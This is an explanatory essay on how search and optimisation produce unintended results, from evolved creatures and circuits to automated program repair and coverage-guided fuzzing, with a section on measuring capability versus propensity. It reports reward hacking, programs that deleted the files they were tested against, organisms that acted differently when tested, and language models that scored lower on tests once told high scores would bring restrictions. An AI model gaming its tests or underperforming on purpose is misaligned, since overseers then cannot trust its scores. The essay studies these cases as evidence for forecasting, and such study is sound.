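# Unintended capabilities from search and optimisation, and what they mean for forecasting dangerous AI capabilities

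## How a search can produce what nobody asked for

In computing, a search, also called optimisation, generates candidates, scores them and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Engineers use a search when they can recognise a good result but cannot easily build one by hand, such as a way for a robot to walk or an input that crashes a program. Since the 1990s, researchers have reported searches that returned results they had neither asked for nor foreseen. Many of these results were harmless. Unforeseen results matter more now that companies build AI systems by search, because one may be a dangerous capability, meaning one that could enable severe harm, such as advanced hacking or help with biological weapons.

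### The loop

Every search repeats a few steps: generate some candidates, score them, keep what scored well, and start again from there.

Simulated evolution follows these steps almost literally. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that evolution needs only replication, variation and selection, and a computer can supply all three. A program copies a data structure (the "genome"), changes parts of the copies at random, and breeds the next generation from the copies with the best scores. The scoring rule, called the fitness function, might be the distance a legged robot walks before it falls over. Some experiments have no fitness function. Instead, digital organisms compete for memory or processor time, and the ones that copy themselves successfully fill the available space.

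Fuzzing tests software by feeding a program many generated inputs and watching for failures. Google's fuzzer *american fuzzy lop* starts with a queue of sample files. It takes a file, trims it, alters it repeatedly and runs the program on each altered version. If a version makes the program move between internal states in a way the tool has not recorded before, the tool adds that version to the queue to be altered in turn. The documentation describes this as a genetic algorithm, a kind of search modelled on evolution. The tool selects files because they produce new state transitions, even though the tester is looking for crashes.

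In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward, and is adjusted to make the rewarded actions more likely. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had already described a machine in which a reward signal made the events leading up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal made them less likely to. He also likened changes in the machine to mutation and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts one system instead of a population, so "keeping" what scored well means strengthening the system's tendency to do it.

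### What fixes the result

Apart from chance, what a search returns depends on three things: the objective (the score it maximises), the search space (everything it could in principle produce), and the amount of search. The designer's intentions affect the result only as far as the designer managed to write them into the objective or the limits of the search space.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. The flip scored well under the objective, and it was in the search space because the arm could turn a block over.

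The amount of search is easier to overlook. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss, and that the weaker one may then end up closer to what the designer wanted. The same score can therefore work well with a modest search and fail with a large one.

The same process also produces welcome surprises. AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol astonished human experts and helped the program win the game. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the flipped block at opposite ends of one spectrum, but concede that they have no objective way to divide it.

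### Three routes to an unintended result

**The search gets a high score in an unforeseen way.** The flipped block is one example. Another is Karl Sims's simulated creatures, which were meant to walk but instead grew tall and fell over. Krakovna and colleagues call this specification gaming. The more common term for AI systems is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that the designers did not intend and would reject. Lehman and colleagues think this is probably the most common way in which digital evolution surprises people, because exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. This is an informed opinion based on anecdotes that researchers sent in, not a count.

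The general rule is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*). *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates a mild version with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is only imperfectly correlated with skill, so the tallest candidate will often not be the best. In a worse version, called extremal in the same work, selection is strong enough to pick candidates outside the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. Behaviour then changes sharply as the search grows, so a trial run with a small search gives little warning.

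How badly optimising a measure can go wrong depends on the gap between the measure and the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat that gap as a random quantity and study how the correlation between goal and measure changes as optimisation pushes the measure up. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how often very large gaps occur. If very large gaps are rare but not vanishingly rare, the candidates with extreme scores will mostly be those with extreme gaps, so choosing by score selects for the gap more than for the goal. Unfortunately, designers have less data about the tail than about any other part of the distribution.

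**The search exploits a flaw in the environment.** Most searches run in a simulator, and simulators contain bugs. In one case from Krakovna and colleagues, a simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The error was in the simulated physics, so the fix is to patch the simulator. Lehman and colleagues call this "unintended debugging", since each exploit shows researchers where the simulator is wrong.

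Krakovna and colleagues argue that such flaws also matter outside simulators. They trace the flaws to assumptions that designers don't realise they are making, and designers make those about the real world too. Their example is a traffic management system whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes.

**A skill learned for one purpose serves another.** Biologists call this exaptation. According to a leading theory, feathers first evolved in dinosaurs to regulate temperature and only later served for flight. In such cases, the search can deliver what its designers wanted, with no fault in the score or the environment, and the product turns out to have a further use. This route is hard to monitor because no suspiciously high score prompts anyone to look. It is also the natural one to worry about in language models, which are first trained to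 predict the next word of a text. Whatever a model learns for that purpose can then be used for other work. Some abilities, known as emergent abilities, are near zero in smaller models and appear in larger ones, often abruptly.

### Reading the code, and being surprised

A programmer who wrote every line of a search may still fail to predict what it will return. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency". He attributed the view that machines cannot surprise us to the false assumption that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at once.

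Langton's ant is a very short program that produces a pattern its rules don't specify. The ant moves one cell at a time over a grid of black and white cells. If it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. If it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant builds a "highway", a repeating strip of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction. Lehman and colleagues link such cases to a well-known result in theoretical computer science: the outcome of many programs can't be predicted without running them.

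The product of a search is harder to predict from the code, which specifies only how to alter candidates, how to score them and which to keep. The product also depends on the results of a long series of trials, which are not in the code. Examining the finished product gives only limited help. A large AI model has billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Observing a program's outputs may not be enough to predict its behaviour either. Turing had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

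Whether a behaviour is surprising depends on the observer. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère built this into a test for "emergent" behaviour in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*. A designer describes a system in terms of its local rules, and an observer who knows the design describes the running system in terms of its overall behaviour. The behaviour counts as emergent if the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer. Simulated birds that flock by following three steering rules passed the test when they first appeared in 1987. They arguably no longer do, even though the program is the same, because computer graphics has made the technique familiar.

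A result is unexpected if a particular person, at a particular time, did not predict it, and unintended if the designers were not aiming for it. A result can be only one of these: a researcher may expect a search to cheat without wanting it to, and AlphaGo's makers wanted winning moves but did not foresee a particular one that it played. Here, an unintended capability is one that a search produced although no designer aimed at it or predicted it.

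It is hard to tell afterwards whether anyone predicted the result. People overestimate how foreseeable an event was once they know it happened, and Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this hindsight bias. Ronald and colleagues mention the sensible precaution of writing down one's expectations before the run.

Surprise also comes in degrees. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) imagine an engineer who evolves a robot to clear rubbish from office floors. In tests it removes 72% of the items, but the engineer cannot explain its strange paths across the room. This surprise is within known bounds because the robot does the job it was evolved for. At the far end of their scale, the result takes the observer completely aback. Engineers can use theory to judge how far to trust a conventional design, but they have no such theory for an evolved one, so Ronald and Sipper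 argue that only an extremely rigorous testing regime can justify confidence in it.

### Capability and propensity

Such tests can measure a system's capability or its propensity. A capability is what the system can do when it tries or when someone directs it to. A propensity is how often it does something of its own accord under given conditions. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, say that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Their example is a man named Kevin who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Showing him some vases and checking his answers tests his capability. However many he gets right, the test won't show his propensity to speak up on noticing a forgery on a friend's mantelpiece.

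Capabilities and propensities also behave differently in the mathematics of testing. In a standard model of capability, the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability of the person or system, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the probability changes, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the probability of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, observe that a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. They therefore multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) and σ(a(u − θ)), where θ is now the propensity, and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1 halfway between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

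One test question offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A risk-seeking system picks the 1% chance of $500 and a risk-averse one picks the certain $10. Both miss the option with the highest average value, although the calculation is easy.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six families of language models towards one end or the other of four such scales. Capabilities and propensities together predicted the models' answers better than either did alone. The scales included risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, which are far from dangerous propensities, and the questions were kept easy so that limited ability would not obscure the effect of propensity. The result supports measuring the two separately, but it does not yet show that anyone can measure a propensity to cause harm.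 *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to further traits.

This distinction matters for forecasting. If a system has never done something harmful in ordinary use, that is evidence about its propensity, but much weaker evidence about what it could do for a user who set out to misuse it. The risk of misuse depends on the system's capability. To undermine human control without instructions, a system would also need the propensity to use that capability, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a separate condition.

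Tests can also confuse capability with propensity. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. A tester who saw only the scores would have concluded that the models lacked a capability, when in fact they had become less inclined to show it.

Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing methods did not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release, and that no testing could anticipate every way a system might fail. They say this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma", because rules made early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. How severe the dilemma is depends on how much anyone can know about a harmful capability before it appears.

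## Evolved creatures, programs and circuits, 1994 to 2018

The first large body of evidence on unintended results comes from simulated evolution. The results were harmless, and the systems were small enough that researchers could often work out what had happened. They then usually changed the set-up and reran the search, so the record also shows whether their fixes worked.

### Creatures that fell over

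In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated physical world. Each creature's body evolved together with a small neural network that moved it by applying turning forces at its joints. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims scored land creatures by their average speed over the ground during a ten-second simulated life. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement, but they became tall and rigid and got their speed by falling over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

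A tall body stores energy when it stands upright, and a fall turns that energy into speed. The score did not distinguish this speed from the speed of walking, but anyone watching the creatures can see the difference. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims points viewers to video "bloopers" that show unexpected methods of cheating.

To stop the falling, Sims gave each creature time to collapse before its movement began to count. He found other exploits when he evolved swimming and jumping. The simulator calculated motion in small steps, and its errors built up when a body part moved fast, so some swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small parts of their bodies. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims fixed these bugs, the creatures evolved many physically realistic ways of moving.

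Peter Krcah had less success with his first fix, which closed one loophole but opened another. He used a different simulator to breed creatures that jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This mostly worked, but occasionally the winner was a tall tower that never moved, so he changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some of the next creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better. When he watched them, he saw a heavy "head" on a long thin pole, which kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot high into the air.

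### A circuit tied to its chip

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, tested every candidate on a real field-programmable gate array, a chip whose small logic cells a computer can rewire. A string of 1,800 bits set the wiring and function of 100 cells in one corner of the chip. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one by holding its output voltage high for one and low for the other. Engineers would normally use a clock or external timing components, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task impossible. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the input lasts about 100,000 times longer.

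The score was the difference between the circuit's average output for the two signals, measured over ten half-second bursts in random order. Thompson needed several attempts to design it. He had earlier tried checking only whether the output was above or below a threshold, but this failed. Circuits that merely copied their input to their output could also get a small score through measurement effects, and the search then got stuck on them, so he recalibrated the score to give these circuits zero.

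After 5,000 generations and two to three weeks, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that the circuit needed only 32 of the 100. Some of the 32 had no wired path to the output, yet performance fell when he held them constant, in one case severely. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

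Thompson's circuit could tell the signals apart, as he wanted, but it unexpectedly used physical effects that conventional digital design ignores or suppresses, which made it sensitive to its surroundings. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, but Thompson's measurements suggest it was less fragile than that implies. It worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved. The output began to flicker when he took it beyond that range, using a 60-watt bulb to warm it and opening the windows on a cool evening to chill it.

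Thompson also moved the final population to a different part of the same chip. The former best circuit's score dropped by about 7%, but another circuit in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect. After a further 100 generations, performance was perfect again. He proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that depended on one chip would score poorly. He expected this to work but had not yet tried it.

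### An oscillator that was a radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a stranger case of a circuit depending on its surroundings. Layzell wanted a circuit that oscillated at 25 kHz without capacitors, the usual timing components. His search connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. In preliminary experiments, he rewarded only oscillation, which failed because random transistor networks almost never oscillate. He therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

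For outputs above 60 Hz, the score was a + k(f_min/f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|), where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency, f_target the 25 kHz target, and k a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency in the sample, f_min/f_max, gave steadier outputs a higher score. At 60 Hz or below, the score was just a. This cut-off stopped circuits from earning frequency points by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, so the experimenters had anticipated one outside signal that might inflate the score.

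Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, which stayed stable for the two thousandths of a second of the test. The printed tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Rewarding noise had restarted a stalled search, but it also allowed radio receivers to score well.

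Other circuits depended on equipment that nobody thought of as part of the experiment. Some stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because they used it as a path to ground. Others oscillated until someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced the radio, because its programmer must decide beforehand which outside signals to include and how they affect the circuit.

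Bird and Layzell do not report repeating the experiment with the radio loophole closed. The general remedy is to constrain the search, but Bird, Layzell and colleagues warn in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* that, although this makes the circuits more robust, it also prevents the search from reaching the unconventional designs that made the method attractive.

### Repairs that passed the tests

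GenProg repairs software automatically by breeding altered versions of a faulty program. Versions that pass more tests have more offspring. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) describes tests that compared a program's output with a trusted answer stored in a file. GenProg produced a version that deleted the file and output nothing, which the tests counted as a match.

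The researchers noticed because many perfect scores appeared suddenly after several generations. They read the programs and found them still clearly broken, though the scores alone would have suggested that the whole population had solved the problem at once. Lehman and colleagues add that a single program had deleted the files for all the programs, so the rest of its generation received perfect scores too.

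Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, gives several other examples. A web server with five tests had a security bug in the part that accepted data from users. GenProg removed that part, and the bug with it. Adding a sixth test led to a good repair. For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which is never out of order. More tests again produced a better repair. A limit on processor time, meant to catch programs that ran forever, led to programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

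Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually produced properly repaired programs in the cases of the deleted answers, the empty list and the sleeping programs. Weimer concludes that a repair can be only as good as the weaker of the repair technique and the tests. He suggests asking of any test whether a program that is empty, loops forever or always crashes could pass it.

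### Organisms that behaved differently when tested

Charles Ofria wanted to study how self-copying digital organisms become robust to harmful mutations, so he tried to stop their copying speed from improving. Organisms that performed certain computing tasks ran faster and therefore copied themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system removed it.

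Copying speeds stayed constant at first and then unexpectedly started to rise. After some confusion, Ofria realised that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment. This required no foresight. The test removed mutants that were fast on its inputs and spared any that were fast only on others, and the spared ones spread. (Some language models can also recognise tests.)

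Ofria first tried to fix this by drawing the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but copying speeds still rose, because the organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then out-copy its rivals. Finally, he tracked copying speeds along each line of descent and removed any organism that would have out-copied its ancestors. This worked, and it no longer relied on how a mutant behaved in one isolated trial.

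### The collection

Sims's creatures, Thompson's circuit, Ofria's organisms and most of the false repairs appear in the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Its organisers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution and received more than 90 submissions. They published 27 in 2018. Researchers told their own stories, and the organisers checked the facts. They sorted the anecdotes into four categories:

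- **Selection gone wild:** the search reveals a gap between what the experimenter asked for and what the experimenter meant to ask for. The falling creatures, the false repairs and Ofria's organisms belong here. So do some neural networks that were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. Food and poison always alternated, so the networks ignored the food and reversed their last response. Putting the items in random order solved the problem.
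- **Unintended debugging:** the search exposes and exploits an unknown bug in software or hardware. In a 1997 student contest of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.
- **Exceeded expectations:** the search finds a legitimate solution that is better than the experimenter expected or thought possible. Thompson's circuit is in this group.
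- **Convergence with biology:** the search arrives at something found in nature, although the medium and conditions are very different. Thomas Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra, his world of self-copying programs. The first time it ran without crashing, it produced complex ecologies, including parasites that used their neighbours' code to copy themselves.

The categories overlap. Deleting the trusted answers, for example, exploited both a badly chosen score and a flaw in the testing software, which accepted a missing file. Experimenters welcomed many of the results in the last two categories, so the collection is more than a list of failures.

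### How often it happens

The collection shows that searches can produce surprises in many kinds of system. It can't show how often they do, because the organisers asked for surprises and then chose what they called a "greatest hits" selection. Nobody knows how many searches the contributors and their colleagues ran without incident. Dividing 27 by 90 gives only the share of stories that the organisers picked. Estimating the share of searches that go wrong would require checking every search in some defined group in the same way.

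Lehman and colleagues go further and conclude that surprise in digital evolution is common. They may be right, but their evidence is weak. Similar exploits did recur in separate projects, which is some evidence that they were not a quirk of one program. Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how several groups rebuilt and extended Sims's work on ordinary computers. Krcah's somersaulting jumpers came from one later system. In another, soft-bodied robots shrank to a few cells, which made the simulator take coarser time steps. They then vibrated across the floor by repeatedly sinking into it and being pushed out.

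Reports of single experiments sometimes include the total number of runs. Bird and Layzell report that 10 of their 20 runs produced oscillators, but they don't say how many produced radios.

Publication habits bias the record in the other direction. Researchers tend to see an exploit as a nuisance unrelated to their question, so they fix it and report only the final successful experiment. Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) for the case of the deleted answers, but the paper does not mention the deletion. It does report that the team ran its evolved programs in a virtual machine for safety and that some of them ignored the standard signals to stop. A survey of published papers would therefore have missed the best-known episode in the project's history.

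Exploits that nobody notices are missing from both papers and collections. People noticed the false repairs because the scores were suddenly perfect, and the radios because someone connected an oscilloscope. A trick that raised the score only a little could easily pass for progress. So the true rate of exploits could be higher or lower than the anecdotes suggest. Lehman and colleagues propose surveying researchers in the field about how often they are surprised, which would be a first step towards estimating the rate, though it would rely on self-reports.

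In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (2025), Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues now value GenProg mainly as an "existence proof" that a program can generate useful patches automatically. The anecdotes are useful in the same way. One well-documented anecdote is enough to show that a search can produce the kind of result it describes, but even a hundred hand-picked ones would not show how likely the next search is to do so.

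### Whether the experimenters should have seen it coming

A sceptic might say that these stories reveal only carelessness, because the experimenter defined the search space and overlooked the part where the search found something. The sceptic might add that the experimenter could have foreseen the result, since everyone knows that tall things fall over.

Lehman and colleagues reply that hindsight bias makes such results seem obvious. A reader who already knows about Sims's falling creatures is a poor judge of whether he could have foreseen them. This is a fair reply, but it does not prove that the results were unpredictable. None of these experimenters is known to have asked independent experts for predictions before the run, and most of what we know about their own expectations comes from accounts they gave afterwards.

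Better evidence comes from researchers who missed a new exploit even after seeing an earlier one. Krcah and Ofria each redesigned their experiments to prevent an exploit they had just seen, and each missed the next. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between the atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, the next search violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

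Antoine Cully and colleagues searched for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of the percentage of time each foot touched the ground. They had considered the case where all six feet touched it 0% of the time and assumed that no gait was possible, but the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Lehman and colleagues report that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, although new simulations still surprise them. They advise researchers to look for loopholes in their own experiments as an adversary would, and to watch the evolved solutions regularly as well as read the scores.

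In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft when they land on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. He could find no bug in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the simulator. Some solutions applied a force so large that the number exceeded what the computer could store and became zero, which the simulator treated as a perfectly gentle landing. This led Feldt to propose using evolution deliberately to find bugs and explore unusual behaviour in software.

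## Fuzzing: automated testing with random inputs

Feldt wanted to use evolution to find bugs, but testers were already finding them with random input alone. The practice began one stormy night in the late 1980s, when a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin was working from home over a telephone line. The rain caused noise on the line, which kept adding stray characters to his commands. He was surprised that these characters crashed basic system programs.

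Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989; journal version 1990) turned this accident into an experiment in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They wrote a program called "fuzz" that generates random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard Unix programs, including editors, compilers and mail programs. They tested seven versions of Unix, but only one program on one of those versions. Most programs received twelve kinds of input: streams of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 characters, with or without unprintable characters, and with or without the zero character.

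Between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung on the six versions that Miller and colleagues tested widely. One of the six was a commercial product that IBM had already tested, yet 12 of its 49 programs failed. Miller and colleagues concluded that random input finds errors that ordinary testing easily misses. Most of the causes were mundane. Many programs kept storing characters after running out of room for them. A program for converting units looped forever because, after detecting an arithmetic error, it added one to an error count and returned to the step that had caused the error.

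Miller, Koski and colleagues found in *Fuzz Revisited* (1995) that every system they could compare with the first study had become noticeably more reliable, but failure rates were still significant. In 2000 the group tested Windows programs, and Miller and Cooksey recall that random mouse and keyboard events crashed or hung at least 45% of them.

### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

Miller's program generated inputs but did not select among them, so its later inputs were no better than its first. Coverage-guided fuzzing adds selection by keeping any input that increases coverage, the share of the program that tests have run. For example, *american fuzzy lop* takes an input from its queue, alters it, runs the program on it, and adds the altered input to the queue if the program did something new.

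AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* describes a fuzzer that starts with systematic changes to an input, such as flipping single bits, and later makes random changes or joins parts of two inputs. Extra instructions in the program record which path each run takes. The fuzzer saves any input that crashes the program so that a person can examine it. AFL++ is the successor to afl-fuzz, and its maintainers mark the document as outdated, but *LLAMAFUZZ* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2024) describes essentially the same loop.

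"Something new" usually means a jump from one block of code to another that no earlier run has made. Suppose one run passes through blocks A, B, C, D and E, and another through A, B, D, C and E. Both runs visit the same blocks, but the second makes three new jumps, so the fuzzer keeps its input. It also keeps an input that changes how often a jump occurs, if the change is large enough. A second pass through code that normally runs once counts as new, while a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not.

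The fuzzer adds new inputs to the queue without replacing the old ones. Some earlier tools kept a single input and tried to improve it, but in tests by AFL's developer this did little better than blind fuzzing. With a queue, the search can explore several features of a file format at once, even if no single file could contain them all.

The same document compares fuzzing strategies on GNU patch, a program that applies a list of edits to a file. Each search started from a dummy text file. Blind fuzzing reached 265 different jumps, and its best input contained the first four bytes of a valid list of edits. AFL's full method reached 2,597 jumps and built a list with four complete sections. The comparison covers only one program, with one session per strategy, but the gap is too large to be due to luck.

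### Pictures from the word "hello"

*Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (November 2014) describes a more striking demonstration by Michał Zalewski, who wrote the fuzzer *american fuzzy lop*. He gave the fuzzer a text file containing only the word "hello". The program under test expected a JPEG image, so it rejected the file at once.

Every JPEG file starts with the same two bytes. Within about a millisecond, the fuzzer tried an input with the correct first byte. The program still rejected it, but took a slightly different path through its code, so the fuzzer kept the input. Later it altered the second byte of that input and found the correct value. It then assembled the internal tables that a JPEG needs, over several hundred generations and several hundred million runs of the program.

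The first valid image appeared after about six hours on an eight-core computer. It was blank and grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall. The fuzzer then used it as a starting point and quickly produced many more varied pictures.

Neither the fuzzer nor its scoring rule contained any information about images. The rule rewarded inputs that took new paths through the program, and only valid JPEGs could take some of those paths. Zalewski writes that he was "pretty surprised that it worked".

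### Partial credit

Suppose a program continues only if the first four bytes of its input are exactly right. Each byte has 256 possible values, so four bytes have 256⁴ combinations. Guessing all four at once, at random, takes about 4.3 billion tries on average.

Now suppose the program checks the bytes one after another. Each correct byte leads to new code, so a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps that input and moves on to the next byte. It needs about 256 tries per byte, or 1,024 for all four. At a thousand runs a second, that takes about a second, compared with about 50 days for guessing all four bytes at once. For n bytes, the number of tries falls from about 256ⁿ to about 256n.

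The second figure understates the work a little, because it is calculated as if the fuzzer always altered the right byte. In a long file, most changes land somewhere else. Even so, the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of bytes, whereas each extra byte multiplies the work of blind guessing by 256.

Smith (2023), in *Advancements in JavaScript Engine Fuzzing*, uses a tiny program that reads two numbers and crashes only if the first is 42 and the second is 43. The program checks the second number only if the first is 42. If both numbers lie between 0 and 99, a blind search needs about 10,000 tries and a coverage-guided one about 200.

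This advantage disappears if the program compares all four bytes in a single step. A guess with three correct bytes takes the same path as a guess with none, so the fuzzer does not keep it, and the expected number of tries goes back to 4.3 billion. Zalewski gives the example of a program that compares part of its input with a whole password. He expected his fuzzer to be much less successful at generating PNG images, which begin with a fixed eight-byte signature. If a program checks that signature in one step, guessing it blindly a thousand times a second would take more than 500 million years on average.

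In practice, testers avoid the problem by starting from a real PNG file. They can also give the fuzzer a dictionary of words and symbols that the format uses. AFL can build part of this dictionary itself by looking for runs of bytes where changing any byte has the same effect on the program's path, because the program is probably comparing the whole run with a fixed value. This method finds only values that are already in a sample.

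The odds of guessing the final result outright can be a badly misleading guide to what a search will find. By those odds, getting a valid JPEG from "hello" was practically impossible. A better forecast would be based on which intermediate steps raise the score. That may depend on a detail as small as whether a program compares bytes one at a time or together, which a forecaster may not know.

### What counts as a failure

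A fuzzer also needs an oracle, a check for whether a behaviour counts as a failure. Miller and colleagues counted only crashes and hangs as failures, so a program that ended normally passed, whatever it had printed. This oracle is popular because it works for any program, without knowledge of what the program is for.

A fuzzer can run a faulty line millions of times and report nothing if it has no oracle, meaning a way to check whether the output is correct. matklad (2026), in *Finding Bugs*, describes a bug in a widely used text-searching library for the Rust programming language. A search for either "any character followed by *abb*" or "*b*" in the text "zabb" should have returned the whole text, but an older version of the library returned only "b". The library did not crash, and another programmer's fuzzer missed the bug because it had no oracle for wrong answers.

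For algorithms, matklad recommends writing a second version that is slow but simple, and comparing the two on many random inputs. Any disagreement means that at least one of them has a bug. A fuzzer that matklad wrote for the faulty library found a different bug first and then this one. Matklad calls this weak evidence, since a known bug is easier to find.

Some faults appear only for certain values, as when a line that divides one number by another fails only if the second number is zero. Once a fuzzer has run that line, running it again with other numbers adds little or nothing to its coverage score, so it can reach full coverage and still miss an obvious bug.

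Memory errors can also go unnoticed. Miller and colleagues found programs that wrote to a wrong address and overwrote other data, and no one could predict when the damage would show. Google's fuzzing service uses AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports such an error when it happens, giving the fuzzer a better oracle for this kind of fault.

### OSS-Fuzz

That service, OSS-Fuzz, has tested open-source software continuously and for free since 2016. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities (faults that could compromise security) and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects.

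*From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that almost none of OSS-Fuzz's findings are false alarms, whereas scanners that rely purely on AI agents often produce many. The crash oracle misses many bugs, but a crash that anyone can reproduce is hard to dispute. Since July 2026, an AI agent called CodeMender has also drafted repairs for some of the memory faults that OSS-Fuzz finds. The system tests each repair, and during the trial phase Google engineers review it before the project's maintainers see it.

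### Language models as assistants

A fuzzer can test only the code that someone has connected it to with a fuzz target, a short program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to a particular function. Writing fuzz targets takes time, so large parts of many projects had none.

Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes using a language model to write fuzz targets. The model drafts a target, corrects it until it compiles, runs it, and classifies any crash as a bug in the project or a mistake in the target. This added over 370,000 lines of code coverage across 272 projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

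The new targets exposed 26 vulnerabilities in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. It had probably been there for two decades, and Google believes that no existing target could have revealed it. In these cases the model helped by enlarging the search space to include faults that more hours of the old search would not have found. Another vulnerability was in a function that already had a human-written target, which shows again that a fuzzer can run code without testing it thoroughly.

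A model can also produce the inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of files from before and after a change that had proved useful to a fuzzer. Random changes often break a structured file, so the program rejects it early. The trained model can alter the contents while leaving the structure intact. It is much slower than random alteration, so the two run side by side. The combination did better than AFL++ on 10 of 15 real programs and on average reached 27% more branches.

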